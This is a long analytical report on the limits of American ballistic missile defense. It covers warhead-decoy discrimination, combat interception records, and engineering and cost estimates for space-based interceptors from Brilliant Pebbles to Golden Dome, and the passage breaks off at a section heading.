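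On November 16, 2020, a Navy ship northeast of Hawaii destroyed an ICBM-range target with an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles. Congress had ordered the test to see whether the Navy's Aegis system could provide a second layer of defense. Conditions were highly favorable, but the ship still had to move to a better position, and the interceptor had to change course more sharply than in any earlier test. The hit showed that the interceptor can reach such a target, which is more than many critics had expected, but a single hit is little evidence of how often it would succeed. The agency estimated that one Aegis site could defend about a fourteenth of the area that GMD covers.

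### Why a balloon can pass for a warhead

A thin metal-coated balloon coasts alongside the warhead for 20 minutes or more because there is no air in space to slow it. The spent upper stage, bits of insulation and other debris travel with them. To hit the warhead, the defense has to tell it apart from all these objects.

Infrared sensors measure how warm and bright each object is. A heavy warhead holds its heat, while an empty balloon warms in sunlight and cools in shadow within minutes. But the kill vehicle sees the objects only about a minute before impact, from perhaps 600 kilometers away. They appear as points of light, and it cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

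Radar can watch for much longer and can measure size, shape and wobble. The finest detail it can make out along its line of sight depends on the range of frequencies it uses, called its bandwidth:

> smallest detail = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A radar with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz can separate features 15 centimeters apart, enough to distinguish the nose of a warhead from its base. At 100 megahertz the limit is 1.5 meters, and a typical warhead blurs into a single point. X-band radars, which work at high frequencies, are best at resolving such detail. The main American one is on a floating platform that must be in position beforehand, and its narrow field of view makes it unsuited to tracking several missiles at once. A newer radar in Alaska can follow many objects, but in less detail.

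An enemy can respond by making the decoys look like the warhead, for example by putting small heaters in them. It can also make the warhead look like a decoy by enclosing it in a metal-coated balloon and releasing empty balloons alongside it. The coating hides the warhead from radar. The balloons can differ in size, coating and temperature, so the defense has no standard appearance to look for. The enemy could probably test these balloons on the ground, out of sight.

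If the defense can't tell warheads from decoys, it has to shoot at all of them. The American Physical Society expects GMD to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so its 44 interceptors can engage 8 to 11 objects. One missile carrying a single warhead and ten convincing balloon decoys could use up all of them.

The enemy can also attack the sensors. It could hit the forward radars with shorter-range missiles or set off a warhead in space to create the radar-blocking cloud described in the section on probability models. In 1963, Pentagon researchers studied clouds much smaller and thinner than a nuclear explosion would produce. Even those caused errors averaging 4 kilometers in the type of radar GMD uses for tracking, and a kill vehicle has to hit an object about a meter long.

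Good decoys still take skill to build. In June 2024 North Korea said it had tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests the test probably failed. Russia and China have worked on countermeasures for decades, so it would be unwise to assume theirs don't work.

### What machine learning can add

Software that combines many weak clues to distinguish warheads from decoys could greatly reduce the number of interceptors a defense needs. If a missile releases a warhead and 20 balloons, a defense that fires four shots at each object needs 84 interceptors. If the software rejects 95 percent of balloons and keeps 99 percent of warheads, about two objects remain, and the defense needs about eight interceptors.

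An enemy would find it hard to make a balloon holding a warhead and an empty one match in every respect for 20 minutes. The balloon with the heavy warhead may wobble differently or change temperature more slowly, and machine learning is good at finding such small, consistent differences. It can't find a difference that the sensors didn't record, so the defense needs both better sensors and better software. Collins (2026), the director of the Missile Defense Agency, testified to Congress that the agency plans to launch two prototype satellites in 2029 that would watch a missile from launch and follow everything it releases. The Pentagon canceled an earlier satellite program in 2013, partly because the satellites would have been too far away to tell warheads from decoys.

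Software also has to learn from examples, and because an enemy is unlikely to provide its real decoys, the Missile Defense Agency has to invent them. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the DOT&E test office's assessment for fiscal year 2025, warned that adversaries are developing new threats faster than the agency can build test targets and computer models to represent them. If the invented decoys are wrong, the software may confidently reject the real warhead as a decoy, and it could make the same mistake with every missile in the attack. More capable AI would help the defense imagine a wider range of decoys, but the enemy can also use AI to design them and gets to choose the final version. Stealing the enemy's design might help the defense more than a better algorithm would.

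For now, the agency's main stated use for AI is the more modest task of assigning weapons to targets during large attacks, as Collins described it. This would save interceptors whether or not the decoy problem is solved.

### The American Physical Society's 15-year judgment

The fullest public assessment of these problems is the American Physical Society's study, first published in 2022 and revised in 2025. The study group's ten members came mostly from universities but included scientists from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. They asked whether the United States could stop a single North Korean ICBM, or ten launched less than a minute apart, at any time in the next 15 years.

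The study's assumptions made the problem easier than it might be in practice. Each missile carried one warhead that did not maneuver, and the much larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces were left out. The study still concluded that American capabilities were low and would probably remain low for 15 years. GMD might provide "some capability" against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures, but according to the study, a larger attack with better decoys would probably exhaust it quickly.

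Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency rejected the 2022 version. DOT&E says GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles using "simple countermeasures", provided all its sensors are available, and the study quotes an earlier version of this finding with little objection. The two sides mostly disagree about whether North Korea's countermeasures would be simple. Even supporters of missile defense accept that the system could do little against a major power. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) calls midcourse defense against advanced missiles "extremely limited".

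Any 15-year technology forecast deserves some suspicion now, and faster engineering could overtake this one, but so far the schedule has slipped. When the revised study came out, the Pentagon expected the Next Generation Interceptor, which carries several kill vehicles, to enter service in 2028. Collins now gives 2030, mainly because of problems producing its solid rocket motors. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026), the main contractor, announced a successful ground test of the second-stage motor, but the interceptor had not yet passed its critical design review. Putting several kill vehicles on each rocket will let the defense shoot at more objects but won't help it identify the warhead.

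### Counting hits in 1991

Combat results may not make up for unrealistic tests, because governments have sometimes badly misjudged how well their defenses were working. During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot batteries fired at Iraqi Scuds aimed at Israel and Saudi Arabia. In a speech that February at the factory that built Patriot, President George H. W. Bush said it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. A House committee later found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds, and doubted even those hits. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society study, says there was no clear evidence of a single successful interception.

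The Patriot warhead used at that time exploded near its target, so people on the ground could see a flash whether or not it damaged the target. The Iraqi missiles also tended to break up as they fell, which could look like a hit. A similar mistake was possible in 2017, when a Patriot battery fired five interceptors at a Houthi missile heading for Riyadh airport. Saudi authorities said they had shot the missile down, but the evidence suggests its warhead flew past all five interceptors and exploded at the airport.

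Even an accurate interception rate can mislead if it isn't clear which rockets it counts. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against small, short-range rockets, reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it engages. Because it ignores many others, it stops only 40 to 45 percent of all the rockets fired at the area it defends. It is sensible for Iron Dome to let a rocket fall in an empty field, but a nuclear defense's interception rate would be very misleading if it left out any incoming warheads.

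### Iran's missile attacks

On April 13, 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with about 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. According to the American Physical Society, about half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the 60 or so that didn't, about ten struck their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away for observers to count. That suggests the defenders stopped 60 to 80 percent of the missiles that didn't fail. If only those ten hit a target, 97 percent of everything Iran launched failed to hit one, but that figure includes the missiles that failed on their own.

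According to Collins, Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israeli bases and cities on October 1, 2024. Lamb and Grego put the interception rate at 70 to 80 percent for both 2024 attacks. Lamb later said in a talk that nine or ten missiles got through each time, which is hard to reconcile with that rate for October. If half of Iran's missiles had failed on their own, as in April, that rate would have let 20 to 30 through.

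The figures for the 12-day war of June 2025 also conflict. Israel's military said at the time that Iran had fired about 550 ballistic missiles, and Israeli officials reported intercepting about 86 percent. The Yeshiva World's *SMOKING GUN* (2026) gave a figure of more than 850, a total that may include missiles from the 2026 war. Iran also fired a salvo at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, said only that Patriot "showed some capability" there, and noted that it did not have access to the Army's data for judging Patriot's performance. This is a reason for outsiders to treat the published figures with caution.

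Public claims about the 2026 war have been even less precise. Collins told Congress in April that the defenses were working "exactly as intended", but gave no interception rate. In June AFP reported in *Israel military says Iran fired nearly 30 missiles since Sunday*, carried by Space War, that an Israeli military official said Iran had fired close to 30 ballistic missiles in the first exchange since the April truce. Some attacks on American forces clearly did serious harm. In November Ben Ari reported that the damage had led the United States to move military assets to Israel because it was safer there.

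The defenders also used up interceptors quickly. Collins said the United States had used "hundreds" of THAAD interceptors defending Israel. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the Pentagon was warning that Patriot and THAAD stocks were dwindling. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF, US need to make the third Israel-Iran count* said Israel and the United States were preparing for another round of fighting with fewer interceptors left.

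A nuclear exchange might be over within hours, too soon for factories to replace interceptors, so the defender would have only those left at the start. American forces recently used the SM-3 Block IIA in combat for the first time, and planners have considered the same interceptor for a second layer of homeland defense. A long conventional war could therefore weaken that layer before a nuclear war began.

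### From Iranian missiles to nuclear ones

The combat record is good evidence that well-equipped defenders can stop most of a large attack by missiles they know well. Those who doubted that one missile could reliably hit another were too pessimistic.

An ICBM warhead is harder to intercept than the missiles Iran fired, because it travels at more than 7 kilometers a second, while Iran's missiles traveled at about 3. Many of the interceptions also took place inside the atmosphere, after air drag had stripped away any light decoys. Short-range defenses can cover Israel but not the United States, which is far too large. In April 2024, advance warning also gave several countries time to prepare.

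The biggest difference between conventional and nuclear attacks is the harm done by each warhead that gets through. Ten conventional warheads did little damage in April 2024, mainly because air bases are hard targets. Lamb estimates that nine or ten nuclear weapons of 10 kilotons each could kill or injure half of Israel's population. If a defense had an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, it would have about an 11 percent chance of stopping all ten. Its chance of stopping all 30 surviving warheads in the running example would be about 1 in 800.

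### The case for a limited defense

Analysts at the Atlantic Council and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, two research institutes in Washington, have argued that a defense against small attacks is worth having even if it could never stop a large one. A small attack could be an accidental launch, a submarine crew firing without orders, or an enemy firing a few missiles to frighten the United States into backing down. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg 2025) recounts that the Obama administration gave up defenses useful against such coercive strikes by Russia or China, partly because it expected both countries to become more cooperative, which has not happened.

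A missile defense may not need to be reliable to counter coercion. If it might stop one or two missiles, the enemy can't count on a small, controlled demonstration succeeding and has to consider a larger attack, which carries a greater risk of full-scale retaliation. The Pentagon's 2022 Missile Defense Review lists creating this kind of doubt as one aim of missile defense.

The Atlantic Council's examples show how large a "small" attack can be. The table uses the Council's figures as reported by two critics, Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. They describe North Korea as having multiple warheads on each missile, but the table assumes only two per missile. The last column assumes no decoys.

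| Attack | Missiles | Warheads | Shots at four per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | 1 | 5 to 10 | 20 to 40 |
| North Korea's full force | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Coercive strike by Russia or China | 12 | 60 | 240 |
| Unauthorized launch by a Russian submarine | 16 | about 100 | about 400 |

The current 44 interceptors could defend only against an accidental launch. A larger force could defend against more, and a rich country could build one. Officials in charge of Golden Dome, the national missile defense program that President Trump ordered in 2025, now say it will first defend against attacks by an emerging missile power or strikes on American leaders.

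Supporters also mention "ragged" retaliation, the scattered and poorly timed launches that might follow a successful first strike. This is the small attack that matters most for near-perfect damage limitation. Fewer missiles arriving at different times would give the defense more shots at each and might let it check whether one interceptor had hit before firing another. But the surviving missiles would still carry all their Russian or Chinese decoys. Even an unreliable defense can only help against an accidental launch, because the missile is coming anyway, but a leader planning a first strike would be provoking the retaliation and relying on the defense to work the first time against decoys it had never faced.

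## Engineering and cost studies of space-based interceptors, from Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome

A defense that struck missiles in the boost phase, before they release decoys, would avoid most of the difficulties of midcourse interception. The interceptors would have to be in orbit to reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China that early.

An interceptor orbiting low enough to be useful can't stay above a launch site. At an altitude of 300 kilometers, it travels nearly 8 kilometers a second and circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, while the Earth turns underneath it. The defender therefore needs enough interceptors in orbit that one is always passing near each launch site.

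### Sixty-five years of proposals

The US Air Force began work on orbital interceptors in 1961 with BAMBI, short for Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept. The Air Force was competing with the Army, which had a ground-based system, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026). The idea returned in the 1980s with President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and took its best-known form in Brilliant Pebbles. Each "pebble" was an interceptor of about 45 kilograms with its own sensors, so it would not depend on larger satellites to find its target. A "life jacket" would power and protect it until it fired. The first phase of the planned defense included 4,600 pebbles.

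In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued in *Nature* that adding Brilliant Pebbles interceptors would cost less than adding the missiles needed to defeat them. They proposed a trial constellation of 100 interceptors for $1 billion. They took the Soviet SS-18 as the target and assumed that it would release its last warhead about 600 seconds after launch.

That assumption made the task look much easier than it was. Using data on a Russian space rocket that shares the SS-18's first two stages, Lair and colleagues calculate that the engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. For the rest of the 600 seconds, a small upper stage, or "bus", releases up to ten warheads one after another. If an interceptor arrived at second 595, the bus would already have released nine of them. Richard Garwin, another physicist, replied to Canavan and Teller in *Nature* that the Soviet Union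 already had faster-burning missiles and could build one that finished burning in 100 seconds.

The program ended in 1993. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2017) attributes this to opposition in Congress and the Clinton administration's lack of interest. *Brilliant Pebbles Is Affordable!* (2019), by the advocacy group High Frontier, blames ideology and maintains that a revived system could run for 20 years for $20 billion or less. The cancellation is weak evidence about whether the engineering would have worked, but the hardware was well behind the theory. The interceptor in a failed 1992 test was designed to reach 2 kilometers a second, a third of the speed that Canavan and Teller had assumed.

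Two large scientific reviews followed. In its 2003 study, the American Physical Society judged an interceptor speed of 4 kilometers a second reasonable and speeds much above 5 highly optimistic. The National Research Council assumed a speed of 5 kilometers a second in its 2012 review. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on missile defense that called for large numbers of space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept".

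### How many satellites it takes

Lair and colleagues used Canavan and Teller's method to calculate the size of a constellation. The method first calculates how far one interceptor can fly before the missile's engines stop. The interceptor's available flight time, *t*, is the missile's burn time minus the release time, which is how long the defense takes to detect the launch, work out where the missile is heading and decide to fire. An interceptor with speed *v* therefore has a reach of *v* × *t*.

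If the missiles come from a field of radius *r*, an interceptor can be as far as *v* × *t* + *r* from the center and still reach some of them. The useful satellites are therefore those inside a circle with an area of π(*v* × *t* + *r*)². The whole constellation is spread over a band of the Earth between latitude *L* north and latitude *L* south, which has an area of 4π*R*² sin *L*, where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,378 kilometers. Dividing the band by the circle gives the absentee ratio. Multiplying by *M*, the number of missiles launched together, gives the size of the constellation:

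> satellites = M × 4R² × sin L ÷ (v × t + r)²

Lair and colleagues applied this to the densest of China's new silo fields, near Hami, which has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometers. They estimated that its missiles burn for 190 seconds and allowed 30 seconds to release an interceptor, which leaves an interceptor flying at 4 kilometers a second 160 seconds to cover 640 kilometers. Adding the radius of the field gives a circle with a radius of 665 kilometers. The field's northern edge is at 42.45 degrees north, and the band between that latitude and its southern counterpart has about 248 times the area of the circle. It therefore takes about 248 satellites to keep one within reach of the field, and 27,319 to keep one within reach for each of 110 missiles.

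SpaceX's Starlink, the largest existing network, has about 10,500 satellites. The 27,319 would provide only one shot at each missile, and a second shot would double the number needed.

Burn time matters so much because the reach is squared. The table keeps everything else in the Hami example the same.

| Burn time | Interceptor's reach | Satellites in orbit for each one in reach | Satellites for 110 missiles |
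|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 640 km | 248 | 27,319 |
| 100 seconds | 280 km | about 1,180 | about 130,000 |
| 60 seconds | 120 km | about 5,200 | about 575,000 |

Garwin thought a missile that burned out in 100 seconds would need to be only about 5 percent heavier than a normal one. A report to an early Strategic Defense Initiative panel is said to have estimated that a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than 20 percent. Russia and China have had little reason to build missiles that burn this fast, though Russia reportedly designed its Topol-M to burn faster than the Topol, which took 186 seconds. Replacing hundreds of missiles would take years and a lot of money, so a defender might have a temporary advantage. But the defender would also need years to build the constellation, and other states could see it being built.

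The same formula shows why Canavan and Teller were optimistic. With their 600 seconds, speed of 6 kilometers a second and 30-second release, about 11 satellites are enough to keep one within reach of a Russian heavy-missile field. The number rises to about 74 with the SS-18's real burn time, and to about 600 with Garwin's 100-second missile.

Faster decisions would reduce the number of satellites needed, but less than faster interceptors would. Cutting the release time in the Hami example from 30 seconds to 15 lowers the total to 22,985 satellites, while raising it to 45 seconds increases the total to 33,007. Lair and colleagues consider 15 seconds possible only with a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated system. Such a system would leave people almost no time to decide and might fire at a peaceful space launch. Because of clouds, the 2003 study assumed that satellites would not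 reliably see a solid-fuel missile until it had climbed to about 7 kilometers, some 30 seconds after launch.

The number of satellites needed grows in direct proportion to the number of missiles launched together. For each missile China adds to the Hami field, the defender needs another 248 satellites, which cost about $1.1 billion to launch and $200 million a year to replace at the study's very low prices. That exchange ratio, in Glenn Kent's sense, is very bad for the defender, because a silo and a missile almost certainly cost far less. But the ratio applies only to missiles added close together. Satellites pass over every longitude, so a missile based thousands of kilometers away would face different satellites in the same constellation, at no extra cost to the defender.

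Countering a smaller force takes fewer satellites, but still many. Lair and colleagues found that countering four mobile launchers at a North Korean base would take 5,646 satellites if the missiles burned for 100 seconds, using the same speed and release time as for Hami. North Korea doesn't have such missiles yet. One of its solid-fuel ICBMs, the Hwasong-18, burns for about 170 seconds, which lowers the number to about 1,400.

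For a Russian field of 34 heavy missiles, the study allows the interceptors an extra 100 seconds after burnout, though most of the warheads would have left the bus by the end of that time. This requires 2,646 satellites for one shot at each missile, or about 5,300 for two. At the costs in the study's table, the larger constellation would cost $23 billion to launch and $4.6 billion a year to maintain. (The text puts the launch cost at $4 billion, which doesn't fit the table.) If the interceptors have to arrive before the engines stop, the larger constellation roughly doubles, to about 11,000 satellites.

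### What each satellite has to weigh

A faster interceptor reaches farther, so the defender needs fewer of them, but it also needs more fuel, and still more fuel to push that fuel. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, the physicist David Wright (2026) works through the consequences for real hardware, beginning with the kill vehicle, the part that hits the missile. With sensors, thrusters and electronics, it weighs about 30 kilograms empty. A boosting missile is accelerating and may swerve, so the kill vehicle must be able to change its velocity by about 2.5 kilometers a second as it closes in. The fuel and tanks for that bring its weight to 95 kilograms.

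The kill vehicle also needs a rocket to push it out of orbit toward the target, and the satellite needs a protective housing, called a life jacket, which adds about 40 percent to the mass. Lair and colleagues used Wright's equations to calculate the total mass at three speeds. The table combines these masses with their results for the Hami field, at a 30-second release.

| Interceptor speed | Mass of each satellite | Satellites | Total mass in orbit | Initial cost |
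|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 715 kg | 27,319 | 19,500 tons | $118 billion |
| 6 km/s | 1,835 kg | 12,452 | 22,800 tons | $112 billion |
| 8 km/s | 5,420 kg | 7,094 | 38,400 tons | $171 billion |

Raising the interceptors' speed from 4 to 8 kilometers a second cuts the number of satellites by about three-quarters but nearly doubles the mass to launch. Even the lightest of the three constellations would take more than 1,100 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9. The satellites must fly so low that air drag brings them down within about five years, so maintaining the constellation would take more than 200 additional launches every year.

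Wright's criticism focused on Brilliant Swarms, a system of 1,000 to 2,000 satellites that the contractor Booz Allen proposed and advertises as able to stop missiles before they release their warheads. The company said each satellite would weigh 40 to 80 kilograms, but Wright calculated that the fueled kill vehicle alone would weigh more than that.

Wright assumed that a solid-fuel missile burns for 180 seconds. The defense needs 30 seconds to detect the missile, 15 to estimate its path, and 30 for people to decide whether to fire. The interceptor must also hit at least 5 seconds before burnout, which leaves it 100 seconds to fly. Booz Allen had described its satellites as traveling in groups of five, which would leave such wide gaps between groups that an interceptor might have to fly about 955 kilometers. No interceptor with the acceleration Wright assumed could cover that distance in 100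 seconds. It could be done if no time were allowed for a decision, but the satellite would weigh nearly 20 tons.

Spreading the 2,000 satellites evenly works better. Each would have to cover about 510 kilometers, and would weigh about 2,490 kilograms if 30 seconds were allowed for a decision, or 855 kilograms if no time were allowed. But over much of the sky only one interceptor would be in range, so two missiles launched together could defeat it. Restoring the groups of five would take 10,000 satellites.

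These results are much less favorable to the defense than the sizing formula. For an interceptor like Wright's, which weighs 855 kilograms, the formula gives about 500 satellites to keep an average of one within reach, while Wright calculates that 2,000 are needed to leave no gaps. The formula assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly and ignores overlap between the areas they cover. Part of the difference comes from Booz Allen's choice of near-polar orbits, which concentrate satellites over the poles, where no missiles are based. A better-designed constellation would need a number of satellites between the two figures, so Lair and colleagues' totals are probably too low.

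Lighter satellites leave gaps in coverage. Wright calculated that 2,000 evenly spaced satellites of 240 kilograms would cover only 23 percent of the sky at a latitude of 45 degrees, even if no time were allowed for deciding whether to fire. Wright argues that partial coverage is no better than none, because an enemy can track the satellites and fire through the gaps. This seems right for a planned attack. Satellites in the same orbit would be 420 kilometers apart and pass about every 54 seconds, so an enemy would not have to wait long for a gap. A force that had just lost its radars and headquarters might have to fire without knowing where the gaps were, but even then only about a quarter of its missiles would run into an interceptor.

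A successful hit usually destroys the rocket but may leave the warheads intact, and they would then land short of their target. Wright found that stopping the engines 5 seconds early cuts a missile's range from 10,000 kilometers to about 7,500. Protecting Alaska from a North Korean missile would require hitting the missile about 12 seconds before its engines would normally shut off. If a Russian or Chinese missile aimed at the American interior were hit in the last few seconds before shutoff, its warheads might explode in Canada instead.

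### Why the price estimates differ so much

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a defense like the one in the executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years, with about 60 percent going to the layer in space. CBO's space layer, as quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, would have 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replacements every year. It could engage ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time. If each missile needs two shots, as in CBO's example, 20 interceptors must always be in reach, which implies an absentee ratio of 390 (390 interceptors in orbit for each one in reach).

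Without the space layer, Golden Dome's estimated cost falls from $1.2 trillion to $448 billion, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*. That would still buy many more ground-based interceptors than the United States has now. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) judged that even the full system "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from a major power, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

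CBO's satellites cost about five times as much as those in Lair and colleagues' cheapest design.

| | Cost per satellite | Mass | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lair and colleagues (4 km/s) | $4.3 million | 715 kg | $1.3 million for hardware, $3 million for launch |
| Booz Allen | about $10 million | 40 to 80 kg | off-the-shelf parts |
| CBO | $22 million | at most about 2,200 kg | launch at $500 per kg, less than 5% of the cost |

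(CBO's mass is an inference from its launch price and launch's share of the cost.)

Launch is about 70 percent of the cost in the first row and less than 5 percent in the last. The two studies differ mostly in their hardware prices. Lair and colleagues took their $1.3 million from a 1991 government estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, adjusted for inflation, and say that hardware is unlikely to cost so little. The estimate was also for a much smaller interceptor. Because Brilliant Pebbles was never built in quantity, nobody knows whether even that interceptor would have met the estimate.

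Existing hardware is far more expensive. The kill vehicle on some current homeland interceptors cost about $60 million in today's money, and a complete SM-3 Block IIA costs almost $30 million. The United States buys these in small numbers, though, and building 1,600 satellites a year should make each one cheaper. CBO's estimate of $22 million per satellite is already well below the price of that kill vehicle, even though the satellite also includes a booster and life jacket. CBO's figure seems a more reasonable guess than $1.3 million, but no factory has ever made such complex weapons at 1,600 a year.

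The 27,319 satellites for Hami would cost about $45 billion at $1.3 million each for hardware plus CBO's launch price, or about $600 billion at CBO's price per satellite. Replacing a fifth of them each year would cost $9 billion to $120 billion.

Much of the remaining confusion about cost comes from the length of service each estimate covers. Booz Allen offered to develop and deploy Brilliant Swarms for $25 billion. Since the satellites would last only four or five years, Wright put the 20-year cost at $85 billion to $105 billion. His estimate does not include the added cost of the heavier satellites that the job would require.

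The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion over ten years, up from the $175 billion that President Trump announced in May 2025. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told lawmakers that outside analysts were "not estimating what I'm building" and were just multiplying the cost of older systems. He may be partly right, but outsiders can't check because most of the design is secret. CBO acknowledged this problem and suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a smaller system or paying for some of it from other budgets. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had made several assumptions about the number and type of interceptors, and credited it for admitting that it didn't know what Golden Dome would cost.

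Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Defense One that the administration "is not actually building what the executive order described" and that $185 billion would buy an incremental improvement on current defenses. His own cost estimates range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the number of space-based interceptors.

### What cheap launch has changed

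In the 1990s and 2000s, launch cost was one of the best arguments against space-based interceptors. The studies that CBO drew on for an earlier estimate assumed $9,800 to $10,600 per pound, according to C4ISRNET (2025). At that price, launching one 715-kilogram satellite would cost about $16 million. A Falcon 9 can now launch it for about $3 million at list price. That would fall to about $360,000 at the $500 per kilogram that CBO expects from larger rockets such as SpaceX's Starship.

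Lower launch prices have made constellations of thousands of satellites practical, as Starlink shows, so objections to space-based interceptors based on launch costs need to be reconsidered. But the total cost has fallen much less than the launch price. Older studies put the 20-year cost at $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors and $831 billion for 2,000. CBO's 2025 update lowered that range by 35 to 40 percent, to $160 billion to $542 billion, as Trimble reported in *CBO Estimates Half-Trillion Bill For Golden Dome Space Layer*.

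Free launches would reduce CBO's newer cost estimate by less than 5 percent. The next large saving would have to come from cheaper satellites, whether through mass production, AI-assisted engineering or simpler designs. Cheaper rockets also wouldn't change how long a missile burns or how long a satellite stays over Hami. Harrison told Defense One that flying prototypes can't show whether the system could grow with the threat, because that is "a matter of orbital mechanics".

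### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

By spring 2026 the Space Force had nonetheless awarded 20 contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies to find out what industry can build. In August Guetlein confirmed that all 12 had passed the first of four milestones (Edwards 2026, *Gen. Guetlein*). The companies include Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, and flight demonstrations are due in 2027 (Jamison 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). The Space Force aims to demonstrate a capability that works with the rest of Golden Dome by 2028.

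Golden Dome's first large tests focused on software and command systems. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Brian Gibson as saying that the tests were designed to check new links between sensors and weapons. Releasing interceptors quickly requires those links, but such tests do not show whether an interceptor can fly out of orbit and hit an accelerating rocket.

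Even the program's leaders no longer treat boost-phase interceptors as certain. Guetlein told lawmakers in April that if the Pentagon could not afford them, "we will not go into production". By May, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) was describing them as no longer intrinsic to the program.

The Pentagon is also exploring interceptors in orbit that would hit warheads in midcourse, which CBO left out of its estimate. Under the sizing formula, giving an interceptor 15 minutes to reach its target instead of 160 seconds cuts the absentee ratio in the Hami example from 248 to about 8. By Harrison's figures, about $1 trillion over two decades could buy a defense able to stop 50 warheads in midcourse, but only five missiles in the boost phase. However, midcourse interceptors would have to deal with decoys, and avoiding decoys was the main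 reason for going into space. Wright adds that if an interceptor struck early in midcourse, the sensors would have less time to tell warheads from decoys than they do in a ground-based defense.

Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* reported in September that the first stage of Golden Dome is meant to deter a strike on American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation. A system that did both would be valuable, and it might protect the command system well enough to make a surprise attack less tempting. But it would fall far short of stopping Russian or Chinese retaliation.

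A lack of funding is the most immediate threat to the program. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested only about $400 million through the normal defense budget and about $17 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). In August Guetlein warned that the effort would probably end without more funding (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*). In November a former Pentagon official warned that the program might not survive the end of Trump's presidency (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026). Later that month the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing on money committed the previous year (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing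 Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

A constellation that needs replacing every five years is unusually exposed to politics, because its interceptors burn up and Congress must keep funding new ones. Silo-based interceptors can stay in place for 20 years, even if Congress turns against the program.

### Catching what a first strike misses

Most of these studies assume that the enemy fires first, with its forces intact. Space-based interceptors look considerably better for a state planning a disarming strike. The strike would leave fewer missiles to intercept, and the survivors would probably include mobile launchers scattered over a large area, since these are the targets a first strike is most likely to miss. A constellation covers scattered launchers at no extra cost. CBO's 7,800 satellites could engage ten missiles from one area and, simultaneously, ten more from a sufficiently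 distant area.

Because the attacker would also know that retaliation might come at any minute, it could let the system fire at anything rising from the enemy's territory without waiting 30 seconds for a decision. In Wright's evenly spaced constellation, eliminating that delay alone cuts the weight of each satellite by about two-thirds.

Stopping every missile would still be difficult. Suppose the 30 surviving warheads in the running example each ride on a separate missile, and two interceptors engage each missile, each working 80 percent of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 30 is about 29 percent. Any missile that gets through carries its decoys into midcourse, where the ground-based defense is weakest.

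Submarines increase the number of satellites a defender needs because they can launch many missiles from one point. If a submarine in the Barents Sea fired 16 missiles together, the defender would need about 6,000 satellites to fire one interceptor at each missile and about 12,000 to fire two, assuming the same burn time, release time and interceptor speed as in the Hami example. The captain could also wait days before firing, until the constellation had used up interceptors on other launches.

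The constellation would help least if China launched its missiles before the first strike could destroy them. If China launched on warning, the 110 missiles at Hami would rise together, and CBO's constellation could engage ten of them. At CBO's ratio, taking two shots at every missile in that one field would require about 86,000 satellites. At $22 million each, the first set of satellites would cost about $1.9 trillion.

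## How rivals have responded to counterforce and missile defense

Most of these estimates are based on current Russian and Chinese missiles and assume that nobody shoots at the satellites. But if a state took ten years to build such a shield, its rivals would have that time to react. Past arms competition offers some evidence of how fast they would react and at what cost.

### What it costs to cancel a defense

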